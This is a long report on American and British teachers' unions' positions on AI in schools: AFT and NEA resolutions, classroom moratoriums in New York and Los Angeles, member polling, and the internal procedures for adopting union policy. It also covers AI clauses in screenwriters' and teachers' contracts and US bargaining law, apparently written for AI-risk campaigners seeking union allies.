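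The board's version commits the union to lobby at every level of government against the "design, adoption, and use" of unsafe or harmful AI tools. The statement covers AI in education, and its examples of harm are biased results, leaked data and the energy that models consume. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The word "design" could cover the work of AI developers, but a lobbyist who cited the commitment in support of a bill on frontier AI would be stretching its meaning.

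Two years later, at the 2026 assembly, the NEA's delegates voted to develop model policies to protect educators and students from discipline over AI-related identity theft (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers*). An Arkansas middle school teacher had proposed the policy. A Washington state delegate said a teacher could lose her job over faked photos, videos or recordings before anyone found out they were fake. The delegates were asking for protection from their own employers, though a rule requiring developers to label generated video might also interest them.

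### State affiliates

State affiliates' positions can be stricter or milder than the national union's. New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), which belongs to both national unions, is milder than the AFT on at least one point. WKBW, a Buffalo television station, reports that NYSUT's board wants no student-facing AI through second grade, limits on non-educational AI use from third to eighth grade, and teacher supervision of AI in classrooms. The AFT's limit covers all of elementary school, which typically ends with fifth grade. A nine-year-old could therefore use a supervised AI reading tutor under NYSUT's proposal but not under the AFT's.

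By contrast, a task force report from the California Federation of Teachers (CFT), an AFT affiliate, looked for safe and fair ways to bring AI tools into schools, with the union taking part in decisions about them (CFT, 2024). In August 2026, CFT's *Keeping classrooms human-centered* (2026) still described the union's approach as "not a blanket opposition or support". The union asked for limits on what suppliers do with data, paid training, and a right for staff to override an AI system's decision. One of its models was a bill passed in Republican-led Oklahoma that stops schools from using AI as the primary basis for grades or discipline. Classroom rules may therefore attract support in states where teachers' unions have few political allies.

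By November the CFT was asking Governor Gavin Newsom for an executive order to stop AI use from kindergarten to eighth grade for three years, according to EdSource's *California teachers union calls for 3-year pause on AI in K-8 classrooms*. The union's president, Jeff Freitas, called the situation a public health and safety emergency. On 2 December he made a somewhat different demand in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026). He called for a moratorium in "the classroom", without specifying grades, until legislation provides for training, privacy, educators' control over the tools and a ban on replacing educators. This moratorium could end well before three years if the legislature acted quickly, or continue indefinitely if it never did.

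Freitas began the commentary with the campaigners' own subject, loss of control. He wrote that even the creators of AI models fear losing control of them, and he mentioned the "kill switch" among Newsom's policy recommendations. He then turned to what he called a more immediate concern, the effect of AI on pupils' brains and data. Loss of control adds some urgency to his argument, but he made no demand about it. A campaigner might still see an opening, because Freitas evidently expected readers to accept the danger as real.

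The commentary also contains a mistake that a technical ally could have caught. Freitas claimed that the AI in classrooms had nearly doubled in computing power over the summer break. He linked to work by the UK's AI Security Institute that tracks how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Campaigners could help a union with little effort by checking such claims before publication.

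The NEA wants AI literacy to be part of every pupil's basic education, but its Massachusetts affiliate openly disagrees. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls AI literacy "a Trojan Horse" and compares it to the tactics of people who want to privatise schools. The association, which has 117,000 members, demands a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI up to the end of high school. It also gives its locals sample letters, contract language and resolutions for school committees.

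The toolkit includes a worksheet from the Somerville Educators' Union that goes further. The local wants an immediate pause on all generative AI, and on AI agents that act by themselves, until it has agreed on contract language and student policies with the district. The worksheet lists nine potential dangers, such as job losses, heavier workloads, leaked data and mass surveillance. None involves a catastrophe, but the list ends with two question marks, which look like an invitation to add more. For a campaigner with a friend in the local, a members' meeting might be a more realistic place to start than the national convention.

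The Massachusetts association wants AI kept out of schools until people fully understand its risks. PauseAI makes a similar precautionary argument about building more capable models, but its pause would apply to developers rather than schools.

### Education International and British unions

Education International, the global federation, has used its website to circulate American unions' views. *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (November 2026) covers reports that Google would make schools accept its AI tools to keep its search and education services. The AFT complained that Google was cutting off schools' access to useful tools. The NEA argued that schools should never have to use AI and should be free to choose. Education International added that teaching needs and democratic decisions, rather than profit, should guide adoption. All three were defending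 schools' freedom to choose their products, which is more a demand about markets than about model safety.

The federation also published Weingarten's "Devices down" speech on its website, with a note that the opinions in the speech are not necessarily the federation's. A campaigner who found the speech there could easily mistake it for the position of teachers around the world.

British teachers' unions have worked partly through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation that covers all industries. The National Education Union and the NASUWT both belong to it. In April 2024, the TUC published a draft bill on AI at work that would have required employers to assess the risks of an AI system before using it to make important decisions about staff, and given workers a right to human review. Legislators can debate and amend a draft bill directly, which they can't do with an American resolution.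 But the bill's duties fall on employers, so it is no closer to regulating frontier AI than the American texts are.

### The moratorium campaigns in New York and Los Angeles

The New York City campaign shows that a school system can change its policy quickly, and that it can be hard to say who caused the change. Parents and advocates started the campaign. Leonie Haimson addressed a petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, to Zohran Mamdani, then the mayor-elect, giving privacy, critical thinking, creativity and the environment as reasons.

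Some teachers joined early. On 14 March 2026 a caucus of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City local, led a protest outside a meeting held by the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels. A caucus is an organised faction within a union, so its demands do not show the union's policy. A pupil handed Samuels a petition calling for a pause, signed by more than 1,300 people, and he said he agreed with it, according to Fight Back! News' *NYC teachers and community protest at chancellor's town hall, demand AI moratorium*. The caucus argued that AI reduces the skill in teaching and reproduces racism, and one of its leaders added that AI can't unionize.

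Ten days later New York City Public Schools (2026) announced guidance that allowed much more than the protesters wanted. It rated uses of AI by risk with traffic-light colors and put nearly all student use under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. In April the Coalition for an AI Moratorium, a group of parents, educators and advocates, rallied for a two-year pause (Touré, 2026, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*). In June, 29 members of the City Council signed a letter asking for an immediate pause (Fordham, 2026, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*). According to Tech Policy Press (2026), Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district stopped buying software over the summer.

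On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots are banned in every grade, but teachers may still plan lessons with approved AI tools and high schools can run restricted trials, according to MeriTalk SLG (2026). The campaigners won a moratorium, but for half the time they had asked for.

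Los Angeles announced a broader restriction the same day. Pupils aged 13 or over could previously use approved AI tools after some instruction, according to K-12 Dive (2026). LAist reported that the district has now barred all pupils, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on its laptops and tablets for the school year. A committee will recommend what to do afterwards. The most visible campaigners there were parents in a group called Schools Beyond Screens.

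*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) attributes both cities' policies to parents' concern about technology in schools. Teachers took part in New York, but parents, council members and a sympathetic mayor were pushing for the same policy, so nobody can isolate the teachers' contribution. Campaigners who want to build on the moratoriums may need to approach parents' groups as well as unions, and should remember that these groups won by talking about children's learning and privacy.

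### What teachers do and think

The CFT's May 2026 poll of its members is unusually detailed. In response to an open question about their top concern for education and their communities, 10 per cent named AI, which ranked second, behind the quality of education and just ahead of pay and staffing. AI had not registered a year earlier. In a separate question, 68 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on California's education system.

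| CFT members, May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Feel comfortable using AI tools | 59% |
| Think AI makes it easier for students to cheat | 92% |
| Think AI harms students' critical thinking | 87% |
| Think it important to prepare students to use AI effectively | 75% |
| Worry about AI supervising, monitoring or evaluating staff | 69% |
| Think AI will replace them at work | 25% |

The union calls the poll large and representative but does not say how many people answered, so readers cannot work out a margin of error. Many of the questions asked members whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. That tendency cannot explain every result, because 72 per cent disagreed that AI helps students learn more effectively. The bigger limitation is that the union was asking about schools. A member who named AI as her top concern might have meant cheating, and the results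 do not show what members thought about catastrophic risk.

About half the members never used AI for work such as writing grading rubrics or emailing parents, and 64 per cent of those in schools never used it to support pupils directly. Only a quarter never used it for personal purposes or to research a subject. Special education teachers rely on it more. The CFT's report cites a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, in which more than half of them had used AI to help write individual plans for disabled pupils in 2024–25, and 15 per cent had used it to write a plan in full. The centre attributed this to extreme workloads, so a union that restricted such tools without winning more staff could make some members' jobs harder.

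In California, members and leaders seem to differ most over what should happen in the classroom. Three-quarters of members want pupils to learn to use AI effectively, which is compatible with a pause that ends before high school but fits less well with the wider moratorium in Freitas's December commentary. The CFT's August report gives no figure for how many members want any pause. A campaigner should ask the union for one before assuming that its 120,000 members support the demand.

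Leaders and members may also worry about different effects of AI on teachers' work. The AFT's July resolution begins its section on work with the threat of displacement, while CFT members are much more likely to fear surveillance by AI than replacement by it. Campaigners who tell teachers that AI will take their jobs may therefore get less support than they expect. California's gap between leaders and members over AI in the classroom is reversed in New York, where a caucus of rank-and-file teachers organised for a pause before the city's leaders accepted one.

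Individual teachers can be more pragmatic than either. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a New York history teacher, told Sparks that pupils who rely on AI will never develop critical thinking. She also thought teachers need to work with the AI companies and show pupils how to use their products. Leah Van Dassor, who leads the teachers' union in St Paul, Minnesota, welcomed anything that made her job faster as long as people kept making the important decisions.

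In February and March 2026, the EdWeek Research Center asked 596 teachers and school and district leaders how they thought parents felt about technology in schools. Among those working for public districts, 61 per cent said most parents thought there was too much, according to Education Week (2026). This is evidence of the pressure educators feel, but it does not measure parents' actual opinions or anyone's view of AI in particular.

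### The case against classroom bans

Critics of the bans first point out that they are hard to enforce. Companies are building generative AI into the ordinary software that schools use, so a district has to find and switch off features as well as block websites, which Klein reports is very difficult. If Google does tie its education services to its AI tools, a district might have to choose between its ban and the software its pupils use every day. A ban on school devices also does not cover pupils' own phones.

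Christine Wang, a professor of early education at the University at Buffalo, objects to bans for a different reason. She supports guardrails but told WKBW that an "outright ban is just not the right approach", because children already meet AI in voice assistants, online videos and smart toys. Wang is helping to lead a $10 million federally funded project to build an AI reading tool for children from kindergarten to second grade. The tool is meant to help with vocabulary, fluency and comprehension while a teacher stays involved, but NYSUT's limit would exclude pupils in those grades.

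Wang has an interest in the outcome, and so do the unions, because such tools might change their members' work. She also has expertise that most campaigners on either side lack. Her argument would be stronger if classroom results showed that pupils who used the tool read better than similar pupils who had the same time with a teacher. But getting those results would require a trial in some schools.

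Research supports neither side completely. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking. The CFT's letter to Newsom relied on two of the less favourable studies. One, an MIT study of 54 adults, linked ChatGPT to weaker brain connectivity during essay writing. The other, from the Wharton business school, found that students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on a maths test than those who had not.

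The Wharton experiment took place in a Turkish high school, so neither study tested the age group that the CFT wanted to protect. Some students in the experiment used a version of GPT-4 that offered hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, and they did not suffer the same loss on the test. The experiment is good evidence against giving teenagers an unrestricted chatbot for homework, but it also gives some support to people like Wang, who think the design of a tool matters more than whether it contains AI.

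Some of the CFT's other examples support better purchasing more than a ban. One California school district spent $107,350 on a pilot of an AI grading tool that proved less accurate than its teachers, and did not renew the contract. Because teachers rather than students used the tool, a moratorium on student-facing AI would not have affected the contract. A rule that teachers must test a product before the district buys it might have saved the money.

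Another argument against a pause is that it would be unfair. If schools stop teaching with AI, pupils whose parents pay for good tools and know how to use them will carry on at home, and others will not. The NEA's policy statement treats unequal access as a harm in itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools*, by Agnew, Barnard and colleagues, describes a chance for more targeted teaching as well as real concerns, and notes that schools have adopted the tools faster than they have written policies or trained staff. The California Department of Education has tried to fill that gap without a pause by publishing a model policy for districts in July 2026 (*Release of Model Policy*, 2026).

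Supporters of a moratorium can reply that a model policy does little for a teacher who has had no training, and that a year without chatbots is a small loss for a seven-year-old. They can also argue that companies should have to show a product works before children use it. The NEA's statement offers a compromise on this last point by letting a school try a tool before good research exists, provided the school collects evidence and agrees in advance to stop if the results are poor.

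## Getting a position adopted inside a union

Outside campaigners need someone inside a teachers' union to put a proposal before its delegates. Of the two national unions, the AFT makes it fairly hard to submit a resolution, but an adopted resolution stands until the union replaces it. At the NEA, 50 delegates can bring a proposal to the floor, but most proposals adopted this way expire after a year.

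### From draft to floor vote at the AFT

The AFT's convention meets every two years, and AFT (2024) describes it as the federation's most important policymaking body. Only a local, a state federation or the union's executive council may submit a resolution. Under the bylaws printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports* (2026), two elected officers of the sponsoring body must sign the text and certify that the body's board, members or, for a state federation, convention approved it. A sympathetic teacher therefore has to win a vote in her local before her proposal reaches the national level.

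The text must arrive at least six weeks before the convention opens, unless two-thirds of the delegates agree to accept it late. For the 16–19 July 2026 convention, the deadline was 4 June. A campaigner would realistically have needed a sponsor by early spring so that the local had time to hold its own debate. The national office corrects only style, punctuation and typing errors, then sends the texts to locals and state federations.

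Each resolution goes to one of 13 subject committees made up of delegates. AFT (2022), a guide for newcomers, explains that delegates could choose which committee to join. Only a committee's members may attend its session, so a campaigner's allies need to join the one that will consider the resolution. In 2026 the main AI resolutions went to the Labor and the Economy Committee rather than the one on educational issues.

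The committee debates and may amend each text, then recommends concurrence (adoption) or non-concurrence (rejection) by majority vote. It can also table a resolution or refer it elsewhere. If several resolutions cover the same subject, it can back one and mark the others as precluded, which means they normally get no separate vote.

Committees also rank their resolutions. Each committee reports its top three to the floor in the first round and its next three in the second, and the executive council may deal with any that the convention does not reach. In 2026 a resolution's rank seems to have mattered as much as the committee's recommendation. AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) lists 38 of the 104 resolutions submitted, with no more than three from any committee. It does not include a tribute to Kent Wong, a labour educator who had died the previous October, which the labour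 committee recommended but printed fourth in its report.

A resolution's sponsor also seems to matter. Comparing that list with the proposals in AFT (2026) shows that the convention adopted 11 of the executive council's 12 resolutions. Locals and state federations submitted 92 and withdrew one, and 27 passed. The gap overstates the council's power, because the council can choose subjects with wide support, and some affiliates' resolutions failed only because a similar one replaced them. Still, a sentence in the council's draft is much more likely to be adopted than a separate resolution from a local.

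On the floor, delegates may speak for three minutes each and propose amendments. They usually vote by voice. Votes are counted only if the chair decides to hold a count or if a third of the delegates support a challenge to the result, so most resolutions pass with no record of the size of the majority.

The only route for late business is a "special order of business," which covers events too recent for the normal deadline. Two-thirds of the delegates must agree to consider it. A serious AI accident in late June could have qualified, but long-standing worries about superintelligence would not have.

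### Three AI resolutions in July 2026

The Washington Teachers' Union, the AFT's local in the District of Columbia, submitted the strictest AI resolution of 2026. Resolution 50 would have had the AFT lobby for tight rules on AI and data centres, and press for AI use to be blocked until those rules passed. It would also have had the union support any member who faced repercussions for opting out of using AI. In the preamble, the local complained, among other things, that the AFT had grown too close to AI companies.

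The demand has the same conditional form as many proposals for a pause in AI development. But the local wanted to stop people from using AI, while developers could have kept training models. Its reasoning also conflicts with that of the campaigners for a pause. The preamble calls the term "artificial intelligence" a misnomer for "essentially advanced algorithms" that move existing text from one place to another. Anyone who believes that has little reason to fear losing control of such a system.

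The Illinois Federation of Teachers was more welcoming to AI in Resolution 51. It accepted that AI could bring benefits if workers and families had a say in its adoption, and it wanted people to keep making the important decisions about grading, discipline and hiring. It also proposed retraining for members, a working group on automation and a right to refuse AI systems that employers introduced without consultation.

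The executive council submitted Resolution 49, the broad text that became the AFT's current policy. The committee recommended it without changes and printed it first in its report. It then marked the Washington and Illinois texts as precluded.

| | Resolution 50 (Washington) | Resolution 51 (Illinois) | Resolution 49 in committee | Resolution 49 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative clauses | 7 | 7 | 28 | 29 |
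| Block on AI use | All use, until strict rules pass | None | Student-facing AI in elementary schools | Same as in committee |
| Refusing AI at work | Support for anyone who opts out | Right to refuse systems adopted without consultation | None | Union will fight for that right |
| AI development | None | Coalition work for accountability in development | Democratic oversight of development | Same as in committee |
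| Follow-up inside the union | Regulation platform written with locals | Working group on AI and automation | Standards for school suppliers | Same as in committee |

The AFT's adopted text contains only one operative clause that the committee's version did not, on refusing AI systems that employers bring in without consultation. Most of it is word for word from Resolution 51. The main change is that Illinois wanted the AFT to affirm workers' right to refuse, while the adopted clause commits the union to fight for it. This is more realistic, because a resolution does not bind employers and most workers would still have to win that right in a contract or a law.

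The right is narrower than the one the Washington local wanted. If a school district consults its teachers and then introduces a grading tool that some of them dislike, the adopted clause offers those teachers little support, whereas Resolution 50 would have supported them.

The clause very likely came from the Illinois text, since the two share wording. It was probably an amendment from the floor, because the committee labelled resolutions it had amended and did not label this one. The documents do not show who proposed the change, whether the leadership had agreed to it beforehand or whether anyone spoke against it. Sparks reported that the vote on early reading was unanimous but gave no tally for the AI resolution and did not mention the right to refuse.

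It is also unclear whether supporters of Washington's block on AI use tried to add it to Resolution 49 and lost, or decided not to try. The local had already proposed changes to the convention that would stop ushers from deciding the order of speakers, have equal numbers speak for and against where possible, and guarantee committee members access to their own sessions. These proposals suggest some frustration with earlier conventions, but they are not evidence that anyone kept the local from speaking in July. A campaigner who wanted to know what happened would have to ask delegates who were there.

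Illinois got one sentence into the leadership's resolution, but Washington's central demand, which would have changed the resolution's direction, was dropped. One convention is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests drafting a demand on frontier AI as a single clause that delegates could add to a broader text. "The AFT supports independent testing of the most capable AI models before release" would fit into Resolution 49 without contradicting anything in it. The drawback is that the union could easily forget one clause among 29 others.

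### One-year instructions and standing policy at the NEA

The NEA's annual assembly spends much of its time on new business items. Any 50 delegates can propose one, and it directs the union to do something for a year, according to *Trump Looms Large as the Nation's Largest Teachers' Union Sets Its Priorities* (Sparks, 2025). No local has to approve it first. NEA's *RA Business Submission Site* (2025) shows that delegates could submit items until 18 June in 2025, about two weeks before the assembly opened.

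The low threshold of 50 signatures favours big states. *A Look at NEA's New Business Items* (Sawchuk, 2012) reported that California's delegation had submitted most of that year's items. The delegation was large enough to find 50 signatures easily among its own members. A campaigner whose allies are in a small state would have to collect signatures across several delegations.

NEA's *Standing Rules of the National Education Association of the United States* (2025) requires a new business item to be specific and "terminal in application", which means that the work must end. The item must also concern more than one local area. "The NEA will publish a guide to state laws on frontier AI" would probably qualify, whereas "the NEA believes that superintelligence is dangerous" would not. New business items do not override the union's standing policies, and the union occasionally removes one for conflicting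 with them (Education Week, 2016).

Delegates can also set an item aside without deciding on its merits. They can refer it to a committee, or they can object to considering it after its proposer has spoken, which stopped at least four items in 2026. In 2024, a strike by NEA staff ended the assembly early. Delegates had voted on fewer than 10 of about 115 items, and the rest went to the board of directors (Education Week, 2024).

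Unlike the AFT's resolutions, the items come with cost estimates. NEA's *RA Today* (2026), the assembly's newspaper, prints one under each item that delegates adopted or referred. The model policies on AI-related identity theft, for example, would cost an estimated $31,000, and research and materials on pollution and data centres $72,500. Even an item that promises to use existing resources can have a high estimate, as one proposed survey on immigration enforcement did at $263,500.

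Delegates seem wary of expensive items. Excluding items about the NEA's internal operations, they adopted nothing in 2026 that was estimated to cost more than $200,000. They referred six costlier items to committees and defeated or dropped any others. Some of the six were also politically contentious, so cost may not have been the main reason. A small request for an article or model letter would still be a safer first attempt than a national campaign.

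A position meant to last needs a different route, through a policy statement. The NEA says it has nine of these, including one on AI in education, and that only its board of directors can recommend a new one to the assembly. But delegates can propose amendments to existing statements. In 2026 they added opposition to building data centres that harm the environment, and referred another amendment to a committee. That amendment opposed student-facing AI through second grade and included the same limits on younger pupils' use of AI that the New York affiliate's board supports.

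The identity-theft proposal shows how much harder it is to change standing policy. Delegates adopted it as a one-year item but did not adopt a related permanent sentence, which said that AI should not use educators' or students' names or likenesses without written consent. That sentence went to the committee in charge of resolutions, which at the NEA are broad statements of belief.

The most useful text for a campaigner may be the NEA's legislative programme, which lists the laws and policies the union supports. Delegates amended it in 2026 to support keeping data centres a safe distance from schools. A line supporting outside audits of AI developers would give the union's lobbyists a reason to raise the subject with Congress.

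### Why members accept causes beyond their own interests

AFT delegates are used to voting on matters far from the classroom. In 2026 they adopted resolutions on war with Iran, the safe storage of firearms and reproductive healthcare. Such votes require little of members, who may be less willing to support a cause that costs them money or a day's pay, even if it is close to their own interests. In 2026 the NEA's delegates approved an extra $10 a year in dues for ballot and legislative fights and media campaigns, with less than 52 per cent in favour.

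*In the Interest of Others* (2013), by John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi, examines how some unions persuade members to make sacrifices for strangers. It compares the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents dockworkers on the American West Coast, with the Teamsters, the truckers' union. Both could disrupt trade and both won good contracts, but the dockworkers also repeatedly stopped work for political causes. In 1984, members in San Francisco refused for 11 days to unload South African cargo in protest at apartheid. In 2008, the union shut West Coast ports for a day to protest the war in Iraq. The Teamsters rarely asked anything similar of their members.

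Ahlquist and Levi argue that leaders who win contracts with good pay become valuable to their members, who will tolerate some things they dislike to keep them. The Teamsters' leaders used this goodwill to pay themselves very well. Harry Bridges, who led the ILWU for 40 years, used it to ask members for political action.

The dockworkers had reason to believe that Bridges was not simply using them. The union kept officers' pay close to what members earned, made officers fairly easy to remove, and put important decisions to a vote. Members could therefore refuse a request, and when they agreed, each could expect the others to join in. Taking part also exposed them to information and arguments they might not have met elsewhere. Some came to see their fortunes as tied to those of people they would never meet, which Ahlquist and Levi call an expanded "community of fate".

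Dock work alone does not explain the difference. The book also covers the dockworkers' union on the American East Coast, which behaved more like the Teamsters, and one in Australia, which behaved more like the ILWU. But four unions are a small sample, and Ahlquist and Levi chose them for their contrasts. People with left-wing views may also have been more likely to join or stay in the activist unions. Members also did not accept every principle their leaders held. The ILWU's Portland local kept black workers out until the 1960s, although the national union supported racial equality.

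The theory is only partly encouraging for AI-risk campaigners. The ILWU's habits go back to its founding in the 1930s, and an outside group cannot recreate them in an established teachers' union. ILWU members could also act on a distant cause by refusing to work a ship, while teachers have no comparable leverage over an AI developer. A campaigner could still look for affiliates whose leaders have recently won a good contract and have asked members to make sacrifices for others before. She should also ask whether members themselves would vote on the position. The AFT's convention had more than 3,000 delegates, about one for every 600 members, so a resolution can pass without most members hearing of it.

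### Signs that a position is only nominal

Money is the easiest sign to check at the NEA because cost estimates are printed. Under a rule that delegates adopted in 2026, whoever proposed a successful item will also receive a report on the work and its actual cost, and a campaigner can ask them for it. AFT resolutions usually carry no estimate, but some name a sum. For example, the Los Angeles local proposed that the union give $50,000 to UNICEF's work in Gaza. Resolution 49 commits no specific amount.

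A position also needs someone to carry it out. If a union's staff cannot say who is responsible for it, probably nobody is. Resolution 51 proposed a working group to follow AI issues for the AFT, but the convention left it out of the adopted text. Resolution 49 commits the union to promoting its AI training academy for teachers, but it does not make anyone responsible for pursuing democratic oversight of AI development.

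Another sign is whether delegates return to the subject. At the NEA a new business item lapses after a year, so its supporters have to propose it again or move its content into standing policy. In 2025 delegates brought back some of the items that the previous year's strike had left undecided, which suggests they cared about them. The AFT's resolutions do not lapse, so an old one, such as the 2023 text that quotes the extinction statement, can appear to have more current support than it does.

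Candidate questionnaires are perhaps the best test, because they connect a position to the endorsement politicians want. The AFT may soon revise its questionnaires. The convention adopted a Chicago Teachers Union resolution on May Day and the defence of public education, and the committee's version includes a working group to review the union's endorsement process and questionnaires. The review is meant to counter "dark money" in elections, and the preamble lists AI companies among the donors, so a question about accepting their donations would fit easily. Campaigners could also ask for a question on whether the candidate would vote for yearly outside audits of the companies' most capable models.

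## Winning technology rules through contracts, courts and legislatures

A resolution binds only the union that adopts it. To bind anyone else, unions and their allies have had to win a contract, a lawsuit, a change in a government programme or a statute. Over roughly the past dozen years they have won technology rules in all four ways, but most apply to employers and schools, and few apply to the companies that make the technology.

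### The screenwriters' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents American film and television writers. In spring 2023 it was negotiating a new contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. WGA (2023), a table of the two sides' positions on 1 May, shows that the guild wanted to ban the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts, the use of AI output as source material, and the training of AI on work the contract covered. The studios rejected these demands and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology.

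The writers went on strike the next day. After 113 days, the studios' offer included a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The guild rejected the whole package. The strike lasted 148 days, and members then approved a contract by 8,435 votes to 90, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike* (2023).

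The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios (WGA, 2023) has a new article on generative AI. Under it, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer, and text it produces is not "literary material." This mostly affects pay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so a studio could otherwise have generated a rough script with AI and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. The article requires the studio to tell the writer that the text came from AI and to pay her as if she had started with nothing. She also keeps her claim to the writing credit.

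A studio may not require a writer to write with ChatGPT, though it may require software that checks for plagiarism. Writers need the studio's consent before they use AI. The article does not stop a studio from generating scripts with AI, but it removes the incentive of saving on the writer's fee.

| Subject | Guild's demand, May 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing scripts | Banned | Allowed, but does not reduce the writer's fee or credit | Unchanged |
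| AI output as source material | Banned | Does not count when deciding credit | Unchanged |
| Training AI on scripts | Banned | Left open; both sides keep their legal rights | Notice to the guild of some paid licences |
| Meetings about AI | Not among the demands | At least twice a year if the guild asks | Also on request after a licence |

Actors helped the writers by joining their picket lines in mid-July and beginning a strike of their own, which shut down productions that already had finished scripts. AI was also just one of many issues. According to Screen Daily (2023), the guild valued the whole deal at $233 million a year, compared with the $429 million it had asked for and the $86 million the studios had first offered. The AI clauses probably cost the studios little at the time, which may have made them easier to concede once the strike had begun to hurt.

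In 2025 the guild's magazine reported that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material (Written By's *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*). This is consistent with the clauses having worked, but does not show that they did, because the studios had another reason to be cautious. American copyright law does not protect text that AI wrote by itself, and a studio cannot easily sell a film whose script anyone may copy.

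AI training was a harder problem for the guild, because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they pay for and so decide whether to sue an AI company or sell it a licence. The 2023 contract preserved writers' right to argue that they had kept some control over training, but this helps only those who had reserved rights in their work. After the strike, the guild could do little more than urge the studios' chief executives to "come off the sidelines", as Written By puts it.

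In the next round of talks, in 2026, the two sides reached a deal within weeks and without a strike (Fortune, 2026). *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) reports that the guild had wanted payment for AI training and dropped the demand when the studios refused. The guild concentrated on its health fund, which was roughly $200 million in the red. It projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund over the contract's term (WGA).

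The writers did get one new clause on training. Under WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for AI training, and meet the guild to discuss the licence if asked. The clause applies only if the licensee is an unaffiliated company, the studio is paid, and the AI system is commercially available to the public and meant to create new outputs. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to tell the guild. Even when the clause applies, writers cannot veto the licence, and the studio does not have to share the money.

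Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA. Fewer than half of them voted, compared with about three-quarters in 2023. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that the studios had pushed for a five-year term and got four years instead of the usual three. The contract runs until May 2030, so members face a long wait before they can bargain over AI again.

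Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, considers AI an established bargaining issue in Hollywood after the 2026 contracts. That year's actors' contract has more detailed rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Such rules suit bargaining because a studio needs the performer's co-operation, or at least her consent, to make a good replica. The guild had less leverage when it tried to control training, because the studios already owned the scripts.

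### Which decisions an employer must bargain over

American labour law divides bargaining subjects into mandatory, permissive and illegal ones. An employer must bargain over mandatory subjects, such as wages and hours, but does not have to agree to the union's proposals. If private-sector talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect. An employer may choose to discuss a permissive subject, but a union may not hold up the contract over it. A clause on an illegal subject has no force even if both sides sign it.

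New technology often falls between mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees to do the same work. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it ruled that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over ending an unprofitable contract with a nursing home, only over the effects on the staff who lost their jobs. Replacing a worker with software resembles the first case if the employer mainly wants cheaper labour, and the second if it is changing what kind of business it runs.

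State laws, not the federal statute, cover teachers in public schools. Most states that allow bargaining make a similar distinction between a decision and its effects. For example, a school district can normally choose an essay-grading program by itself, but it may well have to bargain over whether the program's results count in a teacher's evaluation, how many extra hours she spends correcting its mistakes, and what happens to her job if the district needs fewer English teachers.

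Unions want to bargain over the purchase too. The AFT's 2024 resolution and the Somerville local's worksheet in the Massachusetts Teachers Association toolkit both claim AI as a mandatory subject of bargaining. The worksheet also makes an argument that depends less on the law: the local's last contract already covered pupils' learning conditions, a permissive subject, because the union had enough power to get the district to discuss them.

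The same toolkit includes a more modest option, a sample letter requesting information from a district. Employers generally have to give a union the information it needs to represent its members. The letter covers the district's AI policies, the programs it uses or has decided to use, the data those programs collect, and the job titles of employees who do related work. The union needs to know which programs the district has bought to work out which jobs they might affect. AI-risk campaigners could learn something from the district's response, but it would describe the district's use of AI and contain little about how the developer built or tested the models.

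Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) clearly shows management's position. The university rejected a union's proposed AI language and claimed the right to use AI in its "sole discretion". Its text would let the union raise concerns at a joint committee, which is close to what the studios offered the screenwriters before the strike.

### AI clauses in teachers' contracts

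By August 2025, only a handful of school districts had addressed generative AI in their contracts with teachers, according to *AI Is Changing Teaching, But Few Labor Contracts Reflect It* (Sparks, 2025). St Paul, Minnesota, became an early exception. Its local union, the Saint Paul Federation of Educators, took up the subject after the district's human resources director said she could not promise that AI would not lead to job losses. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* gives the union's account.

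The local's president, Leah VanDassor, was also unhappy with a phonics programme the district had adopted. Teachers had to give a spelling test and enter the results into an AI tool, which grouped the pupils by their errors and suggested lessons. One teacher told her that grouping pupils and choosing lessons was the teacher's job. VanDassor objected even more to the district requiring teachers to use the tool.

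The local asked the AFT for help and received pages of suggested contract language. The local's opening proposal would have barred the district from using AI as a reason to "eliminate or reduce the positions, hours or compensation" of staff. In the final contract, the district promises not to eliminate members "as an immediate and foreseeable result of adopting" AI.

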